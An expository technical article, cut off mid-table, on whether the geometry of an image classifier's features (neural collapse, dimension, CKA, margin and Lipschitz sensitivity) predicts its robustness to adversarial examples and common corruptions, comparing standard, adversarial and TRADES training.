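# Does the geometry of a network's features predict its robustness to adversarial examples and image corruptions?

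## The two kinds of robustness and what it would mean to predict them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Many classifiers are deep neural networks, which are chains of simple functions, called layers, with numerical weights that a training algorithm adjusts on labelled examples. Such networks can label ordinary photographs very accurately and still fail on two kinds of slightly changed images. Adversarial examples are images that someone has deliberately altered, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the network mislabels them. Common corruptions are everyday kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression.

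A classifier of this kind has two parts. Everything up to the penultimate layer turns the image into a vector of numbers h, the features. The last layer is linear. For each class c, it has a weight vector w_c and an offset b_c, and it gives the class the score w_c · h + b_c, called a logit. The network returns the class with the highest logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe the classifier as a partition of the space of images into labelled regions, with a decision boundary between them. That boundary can be strongly curved in the space of images, but in the space of features it consists of flat pieces, because the last layer is linear. An image changes its label only when its feature vector crosses one of these pieces, so the geometry of the features (how tightly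 each class clusters, how wide the angles between classes are, how many dimensions the vectors occupy) might predict how much disturbance a network can take.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an image x + δ that the network misclassifies, made by adding a perturbation δ to an image x that it classifies correctly. The perturbation must stay within a budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual choice is the L-infinity norm with ε = 8/255. This norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps of an 8-bit image. Other conventions include the L2 norm (ordinary Euclidean length) with ε = 0.5. Robust accuracy is the share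 of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, norm and budget, and values measured under different conventions are not comparable.

The simplest standard attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from an observation about linear functions. Suppose a score is w · x, with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. No input has changed by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, and images have a lot of inputs. Deep networks turn out to be close enough to linear for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the training loss L in place of the weights:

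x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The attack requires one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, a type of network in use at the time misclassified 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones. After each step, it projects the image back into the permitted region around the original, so the total change never exceeds the budget. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a typical setting of ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. PGD can reduce the accuracy of a network with no special training to 0%.

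Badly chosen settings for PGD make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame the fixed step size, which lets the search stall, and the usual cross-entropy loss, which sometimes gives no usable gradient. They propose AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which halves the step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. One version maximises the cross-entropy loss and the other a ratio of differences between logits. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only the network's outputs on up to 5,000 trial images. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested over 50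 models from 35 papers this way. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

A network is robust on an image only if no perturbation within the budget fools it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that nobody can search the whole permitted region, which for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. A successful attack proves the image vulnerable, but an attack may fail only because it is too weak, so measured robustness can be too high but, for the images tested, never too low.

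The most misleading reason for a failed attack is gradient masking, where the network's gradients are useless to the attack although adversarial examples exist nearby. Croce and Hein show that the scale of the logits alone can cause it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of terms weighted by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class, and by the probabilities of the other classes. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, all these weights are close to zero, and a computer with finite precision rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes no decision, so the true robust accuracy is unchanged, but it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and leaves PGD without a usable gradient. Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 defence on which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing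 the logits by a constant made the attack work.

Logits are products of weights and features, so a training method that lengthens the feature vectors or pulls the classes further apart can also enlarge the logits. If the network is then tested with FGSM or a plain PGD attack, the geometric change may appear to improve robustness when it has only made adversarial examples harder for those attacks to find.

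AutoAttack sometimes overstates robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores published defences with AutoAttack, also records the lowest accuracy any attack has reached. The accuracy of one defence, built around a differential-equation layer, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% after testers also tried adversarial examples made against the network it was based on. The accuracy of another, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, mostly through repeated runs of Square Attack.

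Adversarial robustness is far from solved. In April 2026 the top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The entry, a very large network from Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, yet it misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports a higher top score of 75.28% for a modified version of the same network, measured with AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification has since lowered that to 73.10%. The 98 defended models in Bunzel's comparison have an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. A network with standard training scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

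### Common corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard tests of robustness to common image corruptions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The types fall into noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the tests are meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it has not seen.

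Some corruptions are harder than others, so the ImageNet-C score compares each network with AlexNet, an early deep network. For a corruption c, write E(s, c) for the error rate at severity s. The corruption error is

CE_c = Σ_s E(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c)

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is its average over the 15 types. As a percentage, AlexNet scores 100 by construction and lower is better; ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scores 76.7. A variant, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's clean error before taking the ratio, and so measures how much a network loses under corruption and not how good it was to start with. On CIFAR-10-C, RobustBench reports plain accuracy on the corrupted images.

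### Why the two can come apart

Corruption robustness is a network's average accuracy on images altered by a fixed set of corruptions, chosen without regard to the network. Adversarial robustness is its worst-case accuracy, measured after an attacker has chosen the most harmful permitted changes for that particular network. A network can therefore have high corruption robustness and very low adversarial robustness.

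In the linear example, a perturbation aligned with the weights moves the score by εmn. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only εm√n when the weights have equal magnitude. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the aligned perturbation moves the score about 55 times as far as the random one for the same ε. Real networks behave similarly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that most networks misclassify under random noise only when its variance is very large, although there is almost always some direction in which a decision boundary is close. Training on random noise also does little to protect against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of random noise and still measured error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

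Conversely, a network that withstood every perturbation within the adversarial budget could still fail on image corruptions, because fog or a loss of contrast can shift a pixel by far more than the 8 steps out of 255 that the budget allows.

The scores on RobustBench fit this picture. The standard network scores 0.0% under attack and 73.46% on CIFAR-10-C. An adversarially trained network from the 2020 paper *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* scores 57.14% under attack and 76.37% on CIFAR-10-C. It gains 57 points under attack but only 3 on corruptions, and even those 3 may not be due to the training, because the network is also much larger. With extra data, the same paper's method reaches 81.84% on corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken, still made predictions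 noticeably more stable under small everyday changes to an image. A geometric measure could therefore be a good guide to one kind of robustness and useless for the other.

### The training regimes

Researchers mostly vary the geometry of features by varying the training.

- Standard training minimises cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, on unaltered images whose labels put all their weight on one class.
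- Label smoothing moves a small part of that weight from the correct class to the others.
- Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of two images, with the two labels averaged in the same proportion.
- Adversarial training crafts adversarial examples against the network as it learns and trains on them in place of the originals.
- TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, trains on the clean images and adds a penalty when the prediction for a perturbed copy differs from the prediction for the original.

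### Four meanings of "predicts"

The claim that feature geometry predicts robustness can mean at least four things:

1. Geometry tells training regimes apart: robustly trained networks have different values from standard ones.
2. Geometry ranks networks within one regime, so that among adversarially trained networks, say, the measure picks out the more robust.
3. Geometry adds information that clean accuracy does not already give.
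4. Geometry causes robustness: changing the arrangement of the features, and nothing else, changes how the network fares.

Telling training regimes apart is the easiest of these and the least useful. If we know that a network had standard training, we can guess without looking at its features that it will score near zero under a strong attack. Adversarial training also changes many properties of a network at once, and each will correlate with robustness in a sample that mixes the two regimes, whether or not it affects robustness. For example, Salvatore and colleagues report that across 18 networks of varying robustness, robust accuracy falls as a certain dimension rises, though this dimension describes sets of images rather than features. Such a correlation is evidence, but it doesn't by itself establish that the measure would still rank networks by robustness when they share a training method.

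Clean accuracy is the obvious rival to geometry as a predictor because it is so easy to measure, and it predicts corruption robustness well. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the falling mCE of newer architectures mostly reflects better accuracy in general, and many networks after AlexNet have a worse relative mCE than AlexNet. Any geometric measure that tracks clean accuracy would therefore seem to predict corruption robustness too.

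The relation between clean accuracy and robustness to attack can be positive or negative, depending on which networks are compared. Bunzel matched defended CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and in the L-infinity group the defended ones were on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean images. Among the defended models, however, the ten most robust average 93.65% on clean images, compared with 87.49% for all 98. Extra training data and larger networks probably explain much of this, since both are common at the top of the leaderboard. A study that controls for clean accuracy has to do so within a regime as well as across regimes. Otherwise, the two trends may partly cancel and make the geometric measure look like a better predictor than it is.

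To show that feature geometry causes robustness, an experimenter has to change the geometry directly, for instance with an extra term in the loss, keep the rest of the training the same, and then test the network with an attack strong enough to overcome gradient masking. RobustBench lists two attempts to gain robustness by arranging the features, *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *ClusTR* (2020). Their robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.28% and 0.00%. Some other arrangement might still work, but these two failures make it hard to believe that well-separated clusters are enough.

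## How the geometry of features is measured, and what it leaves out

Researchers measure the geometry of a network's features by running images through the trained network, recording each image's feature vector, and computing summary numbers from the resulting cloud of points. Some of these numbers measure how the classes lie relative to one another. Others measure how many dimensions the cloud occupies, or how closely it resembles a second cloud. The success of an attack depends on how fast the features move when the image changes, which none of these numbers measures when computed on clean images.

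### Neural collapse

The most widely used measures come from *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020). Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers, across three types of architecture and seven datasets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In this late phase, the features settled into a very regular arrangement they named neural collapse, which has four parts, NC1 to NC4.

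NC1 is about the spread within classes. Suppose there are C classes (some papers write K) with equally many images in each. Let μ_c be the mean feature vector of class c, and μ_G the mean over all images. Two covariance matrices describe the spread within and between classes:

Σ_W = average over all images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

As training continues, the features of each class shrink to their mean and Σ_W approaches zero. The usual summary, which Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, also use, is

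NC1 = (1/C) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

The symbol † stands for the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it is not zero. An ordinary inverse usually doesn't exist because the class means differ in at most C − 1 directions, while a feature vector typically has hundreds of entries. The formula divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance in each direction where the class means differ, then adds up the ratios and divides by C. For two classes with means at −1 and +1 on a line, and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, Σ_B is 1, Σ_W is 0.01 and NC1 is 0.01/2 = 0.005. Scatter at right angles to all the differences between class means does not affect NC1, so NC1 can be very low while the features still spread out in those directions.

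Under NC2, the centred class means, μ_c − μ_G, become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1). This value follows from the centring, which makes the means add up to zero. If each centred mean has length r and each pair has cosine q, the squared length of their sum is Cr² + C(C − 1)r²q, which is zero only if q = −1/(C − 1). This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF, and C equally spaced directions cannot lie further apart. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between them. With 10 classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees, and with 1,000 classes the angle is barely more than 90 degrees.

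Papers differ in how they measure NC2. Papyan and colleagues track how much the lengths of the class means vary and how far the cosines between them are from −1/(C − 1). Guo and colleagues multiply the classifier's weights by the centred class means and measure how far the result is from an ideal simplex ETF. Their NC2 therefore depends on the last layer's weights as well as on the features, so its values are not comparable with those of Papyan and colleagues.

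In NC3, the last layer aligns with the features as each weight vector w_c comes to point in the same direction as the centred mean of its class. In NC4, the network's decision simplifies to choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the feature vector.

### Dimension

Features with 512 entries may vary in only a few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many, using the eigenvalues λ of the features' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions:

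PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The cloud extends in three directions, but one dominates, so the effective number of dimensions is 2. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3. Neural collapse also affects the participation ratio. If the features of ten classes collapse completely onto a simplex ETF, their covariance matrix has nine equal nonzero eigenvalues and the participation ratio is 9.

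Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to move along the cloud locally. A curve that winds through many directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its participation ratio may be large. The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates intrinsic dimension from distances alone. For each point, let r₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to its second nearest. If the points lie evenly in a small d-dimensional neighbourhood, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a number x with probability x^(−d). The average of ln(r₂/r₁) is then 1/d, so for N points the estimate is

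d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

An average logarithm of 0.1, for instance, gives a dimension of 10.

This estimate tends to be too low when there are few samples. The nearest neighbours are then far from each point, so the neighbourhood around a point reaches the edges of the cloud. There are no points beyond an edge, so the second neighbour is further away than the formula assumes. This makes the ratio larger, which lowers the estimate. The bias is worst for clouds of high dimension, because the number of samples needed to keep neighbours close grows exponentially with d. The method will therefore usually understate the difference in dimension between two networks, even if a researcher uses the same number of images for both.

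### Similarity between two sets of features

Centred kernel alignment, CKA, compares two sets of features for the same n images, for example from two networks or from two layers. Put the feature vectors in the rows of two matrices, X and Y, and subtract the mean of each column. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Put another way, each set of features gives an n × n table of inner products between images, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It equals 1 if the two sets are the same up to rotation and uniform rescaling, and 0 if every feature in one is uncorrelated with every feature in the other.

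CKA can also compare the features of clean images with those of the same images after an attack. But high-variance directions dominate the inner products it uses, so a shift that moves some features across a decision boundary may barely change the score.

| Measure | Needs labels? | Changes if all features are multiplied by a constant? | Usual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1, NC2, NC3 | Yes | No | Clean |
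| NC4 | Yes | Only through the offsets b_c | Clean |
| Participation ratio | No | No | Clean |
| Two-nearest-neighbour dimension | No | No | Clean |
| CKA | No | No | Clean, or clean and perturbed together |

Researchers can also recompute the other measures on perturbed images, as Su and colleagues did for neural collapse. Some also study perceptual manifolds (the sets of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class), manifold capacity (roughly, how many class clouds a linear classifier can separate per feature dimension) or displacement (how far features move under attack).

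These measures don't depend on scale, which is useful. Natekar and Sharma (2020) won a competition to predict the gap between a network's training and test accuracy. In *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, they point out that the average distance of features from their class centre is a poor basis for comparing architectures, since the features lie in different spaces. Their entry instead used the Davies-Bouldin index, which, like NC1, divides the scatter within classes by the separation between them.

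### Which layer, which images and how many

Measurements of the same network's geometry can differ greatly depending on where and how they are made. Su and colleagues measured neural collapse at every layer and found that within-class spread shrinks steadily with depth, more slowly in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. In the early layers of a standard network, adversarial images were as collapsed as clean images, but at the last layer only the clean images were collapsed. Measuring only an early layer would therefore suggest that the attack had hardly affected the geometry.

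Feature geometry is usually measured at the penultimate layer, but Natekar and Sharma suggest that features there may have converged regardless of how well the network generalises. On the competition's public tasks, they got their best scores from the Davies-Bouldin index at middle and deep layers before the penultimate one. They were predicting test accuracy, not robustness, but a measure that has nearly the same value for every network cannot rank networks by either.

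The results also depend on whether the geometry is measured on training or test images. Papyan and colleagues computed NC1 to NC3 on the images the networks had trained on. Su and colleagues found that standard networks do not collapse in this way on test images, and that adversarially trained networks are even further from collapse. Robust accuracy is measured on test images, so correlating it with training-set NC1 compares two different sets of data. Guo and colleagues computed NC1 separately for training images, test images, and test images that the network classified correctly or incorrectly. They argue that very strong collapse on training images can be a sign of overfitting.

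Small samples distort all of these measures. With few images per class, each class mean is pulled toward the images it was computed from, which makes the spread within classes look too small and the spread between them too large. If the true within-class variance in some direction is ten times the between-class variance, the expected measured variances with ten classes and five images per class have a ratio of only about 3. The participation ratio is also too low in small samples. Features that vary equally and independently in 512 directions should score 512, but 512 images give only about 256. CKA is too high in small samples, and two unrelated sets of 512 random features compared on 512 images score about 0.5.

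### Margin and sensitivity

Even with perfect measurements, clean features cannot show whether a network is robust. The reason is a short argument about distances. For an image of class y with features h, the distance to the nearest piece of the decision boundary is

m = min over j ≠ y of [(w_y − w_j) · h + b_y − b_j] / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂

This distance is the margin in feature space. The second ingredient is the Lipschitz constant L of the feature extractor, which is the smallest number for which

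‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

holds for every image x and every perturbation δ, with ‖δ‖ in the norm of the attack. A perturbation of size ε therefore moves the features by at most Lε. If Lε is less than m, the features cannot reach the boundary, so no perturbation of size ε < m/L changes the class. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, state this result for L2 perturbations.

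If the distance to the boundary is m = 1 and the attack has the usual CIFAR-10 budget, ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the guarantee holds only when L is below about 32. At L = 10, an attack can move the features by at most 0.31, so the image is safe. At L = 100, the limit is 3.1, more than three times the distance to the boundary, so there is no guarantee.

Two networks can have identical features on clean images but differ in robustness. Suppose each image is a single pixel, with value 0 in class A and 1 in class B. Two extractors both map A to −1 and B to +1, and the boundary is at 0, so both classes are at distance m = 1 from it. In the first extractor, the feature rises with a slope of 10 until the pixel reaches 0.2, then stays at +1. In the second, it rises with a slope of 100 and levels off at +1 when the pixel reaches 0.02. An attacker who adds 0.031 to the class A image moves the first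 feature only to −0.69, so the label doesn't change. The same attack changes the second extractor's label, because its feature crosses the boundary at a pixel value of 0.01. On clean images, NC1 and every other measure in the table are identical for the two extractors, and the CKA between them is 1.

However, a large L does not prove that an image is vulnerable. L describes the steepest change anywhere, and the features near this image may change slowly or in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction.

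L also depends on the norm used to bound the attack. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity perturbation of ε can have an L2 length of up to 55ε, so L can be up to 55 times as large for an L-infinity attack as for an L2 attack on the same network.

A similar guarantee holds for logits. If the logits move at most L times as far as the pixels, both measured in the L-infinity norm, the guaranteed radius is half the gap between the two highest logits, divided by L. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that this bound is tight, meaning that for some functions a perturbation of that size reaches the boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example that the gap is a poor measure of robustness without L. For one CIFAR-10 image, a standard ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2, but the gap falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07.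 A network built to have L = 1 has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 for the same image, which by the paper's L2 formula corresponds to a gap of only about 0.34, about a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

Spreading the classes further apart is not enough to increase the guaranteed radius, because the radius depends on the ratio m/L. If a training method multiplies every feature by ten, m and L both grow tenfold and the radius stays the same. Reducing L is not enough either, because an extractor that maps every image to the same point has L = 0 but cannot tell the classes apart.

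### Can we measure the sensitivity instead?

If m/L is what matters, it makes sense to measure L along with the geometry. But computing L exactly is NP-hard, as *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers takes much less computation and gives a valid upper bound on L, but the bound is usually very loose.

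For a network trained without any control of L, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the largest sensitivity they could find anywhere. Replacing that largest sensitivity with the sensitivity around each image changed the predicted radius by a factor of only 1.13. The predicted radius then differed by a factor of 1.82 from the smallest adversarial perturbation that an attack found. These estimates are rough because they rely on the largest gradients found by searching, but they suggest that margin divided by local sensitivity comes close to measuring robustness. Local sensitivity is hard to find because the gradient at a single point can be misleadingly small, which is also why gradient masking defeats attacks.

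Looking at layers separately can instead underestimate L when the network uses batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature by its size across a batch of images. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that L can then grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix has norm one and so amplifies nothing. The proof uses specially chosen weights and pairs of inputs, and applies to normalisation computed from the batch itself, whereas networks at test time normally use fixed averages, which turn the layer into a linear map with a known constant. In experiments closer to practice, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, noise that added new directions to the input (treated as a matrix) lowered accuracy much more than equally strong noise within the directions already present.

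### When clean geometry could still predict robustness

Papyan and colleagues expected neural collapse to make networks more robust. They argued that a simplex ETF stretches all its directions equally, so the last layer does not amplify noise in some directions much more than in others. They also proved that the simplex ETF is the best arrangement of class means with a fixed maximum length when each feature vector is its class mean plus a small amount of random noise. Both arguments concern noise added to the features, but an adversarial perturbation is added to the pixels, and the extractor may enlarge it many times before it reaches the last layer.

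Their evidence came from DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. They ran it on 100 test images for each combination of dataset and architecture, and measured the perturbation's length relative to the image's. Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452, so a few combinations account for most of the average gain. Collapse and robustness increased together during training, but many other properties of the networks were also changing, possibly including L.

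The theory of neural collapse also cannot tell us whether feature geometry predicts robustness. Most proofs that collapse minimises the training loss use the unconstrained features model, which treats the feature vectors as free variables to optimise. This model has no images, and therefore no perturbations or L, and Su and colleagues suggest that a theory of robust networks may have to move beyond it. Their experiments support this, since standard and adversarially trained networks both collapse on clean training images but only the adversarially trained ones are robust.

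Some training methods deliberately link the geometry to sensitivity. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate an upper bound on L during training and add √2·c·L to the logit of every wrong class, where c is the radius they want to guarantee. The network can reach a low loss only if its margins are large relative to L. If c is too large, the best solution is a constant function, which is stable but cannot tell classes apart. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a penalty on features that change faster than a chosen constant L. A smaller L gives a stronger guarantee but may reduce accuracy. In networks trained in these ways, we expect wide margins on clean images to go with robustness, because training has limited how quickly an attacker can reduce those margins.

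Adversarial training creates a looser link, because the loss rises whenever the attack used in training moves features towards or across the boundary. Standard training and label smoothing have no loss term for how the network behaves near a training image, and mixup constrains the network only at blends of two images. These methods might still keep L small relative to the margin, but they don't guarantee it, so experiments are needed to test whether the geometry of clean features predicts robustness under them.

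## Adversarial training and neural collapse

Adversarial training and its variant TRADES are the usual ways to make an image classifier robust to adversarial examples. Neither produces more collapsed networks than standard training does, so neural collapse on clean images does not predict robustness. Standard networks collapse almost completely but fail under attack. Adversarially trained networks also collapse but resist attack, and TRADES networks resist attack with far less collapse.

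### The adversarial training objective

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ(x) is the network's output for image x, y is the correct label, and L is the cross-entropy loss. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD. Each update has three steps:

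1. Take a batch of training images and set x⁰ = x.
2. Repeat x^(k+1) = Π[x^k + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x^k), y))], where α is the step size and Π moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge.
3. Change the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The original images play no part in this step.

With the usual ten PGD steps, the extra gradients make each update about eleven times as expensive as in standard training.

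The perturbation δ may be zero, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the clean loss. A network that brings its worst-case loss close to zero must therefore fit the clean images as well. But PGD can only underestimate the worst-case loss, so gradient masking can lower the training loss without improving robustness.

### The TRADES objective

TRADES keeps the clean image in the loss and adds a penalty for disagreement:

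L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f_θ(x), f_θ(x + δ))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the network gives probabilities p for the clean image and q for the perturbed one, the divergence is Σ p_c ln(p_c/q_c) over the classes c. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. PGD again finds the perturbation, but by maximising the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The search has to start from a slightly randomised copy of the image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the image itself.

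Suppose there are two classes, and a network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed image. Adversarial training uses only the prediction on the perturbed image, so its loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The TRADES loss adds a clean term of −ln 0.9, about 0.11, to β times the divergence between the two predictions, which is about 0.23. With β = 6, the total is about 1.46, and most of it comes from the divergence term.

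The TRADES penalty does not use the label. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog but gives the same probabilities under every permitted perturbation, the penalty is zero and only the clean term is large. TRADES therefore trains the network to classify clean images correctly and to keep its predictions stable around them, while adversarial training directly trains it to classify perturbed images correctly.

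### The claim that collapse makes networks more robust

Papyan and colleagues argued in 2020 that standard training already brings some robustness, because it leads to neural collapse if it goes on long enough. They followed 21 combinations of dataset and architecture through the terminal phase of training, which begins when the network makes almost no errors on the training images (99.9% accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet).

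As measured with DeepFool, the perturbation needed to fool the network grew over this phase by a median of about 2.5% of the image's length. Most of the improvement during training came in this phase, while the features were collapsing.

The timing fits the claim, but other things changed over the same epochs. The learning rate dropped tenfold at two points in each run, weight decay kept shrinking the weights, and test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points. All the networks followed the same kind of schedule, so none of the comparisons is between networks at the same stage of training with different degrees of collapse. DeepFool also finds a perturbation that changes the network's prediction, but not necessarily the shortest one, so its lengths are upper bounds on the distances to the decision boundary.

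### Standard networks collapse and still fail

Su and colleagues tested the claim more directly by measuring collapse on attacked images. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG11 and a version of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, long enough to reach the terminal phase, and repeated each experiment three times. Experiments on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, gave similar results.

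The standard networks showed neural collapse on clean training images, as expected. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to each colour value hardly changed the collapse measures. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a typical L2 length of about 1.74, which is also the maximum L2 length of an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255. The collapsed arrangement therefore resists random noise, as the theory of Papyan and colleagues predicts.

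PGD perturbations within the 8/255 budget, by contrast, reduced accuracy to about 0%. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by true class, they found no remaining collapse. The features of each class no longer clustered, and the class means no longer formed a simplex. The damage grew steadily as the budget rose from 2/255 to 4/255 and 8/255.

When the attacked images were grouped by the label the network predicted, the mean feature vector of those wrongly called "dog" pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of the real dogs. This suggests that the attack does not simply scatter the features. Su and colleagues call the effect cluster leaping. To show how small the deviations are, they compare an angle of 11 degrees with the 96 degrees that separate any two classes.

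The perturbed features land very close to the mean of one wrong class, although the attack does not require this. The attack only raises the loss for the true class and does not favour any particular wrong class. In a simplex ETF with ten classes, the direction opposite one class mean has a cosine of 1/9 with each of the other nine. Features that moved straight away from their own class mean would therefore end up about 84 degrees from every other class mean.

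Untargeted attacks push images into some wrong classes more often than others, but the collapse measures assume classes of equal size. To keep the classes equal, Su and colleagues also attacked each image towards the next class, with the last class attacked towards the first. Every attack succeeded. The class means of the attacked images again formed equal angles and lined up with the last layer's weight vectors, but the means had unequal lengths and the spread within each class did not stabilise.

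Collapse may therefore give an attacker clear targets. The clusters are tight and far apart, but a perturbation too small to see can move the features from one cluster to another because the extractor amplifies it so much by the last layer.

### Adversarial training produces two matching simplices

Under adversarial training, the networks reached 100% accuracy on both clean and perturbed training images, and each set of features collapsed to a simplex. Su and colleagues measured the angle between the clean mean and the perturbed mean of each class. The angle grew early in training, when clean clusters had begun to form but attacks could still push features out of them. It then shrank towards zero, so the two simplices ended up the same.

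The perturbed features stayed more spread out around the class means than the clean ones, but assigning each perturbed training image to the class with the nearest mean still gave the right label. Training with smaller perturbation budgets gave intermediate results. Under attacks at 8/255, networks trained with larger budgets kept more of their neural collapse.

Collapse on perturbed images separates adversarially trained networks from standard ones, but it is nearly the same thing as robustness. If the perturbed features of every class sit tightly around the correct class mean, the network must classify them correctly. To measure this collapse, a researcher has to attack the network first, and could then count the errors instead.

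At the end of training, the features of perturbed training images formed a nearly perfect simplex, but those of perturbed test images did not, and robust accuracy on test images was below 40%. Measuring collapse only on the perturbed training images would therefore have missed the network's failure on most attacked test images.

### TRADES produces robustness without collapse

The TRADES networks also fitted their training data, with both terms of the loss approaching zero. But their collapse measures were roughly ten times as large as those of the adversarially trained networks, on both clean and perturbed images, and their class means did not approach a simplex ETF even long after the terminal phase began. This held for both architectures, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for L-infinity and L2 attacks. Su and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they take it as evidence that robust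 classification does not require collapse.

| Training | Clean training images | Perturbed training images | Resists PGD? |
|---|---|---|---|
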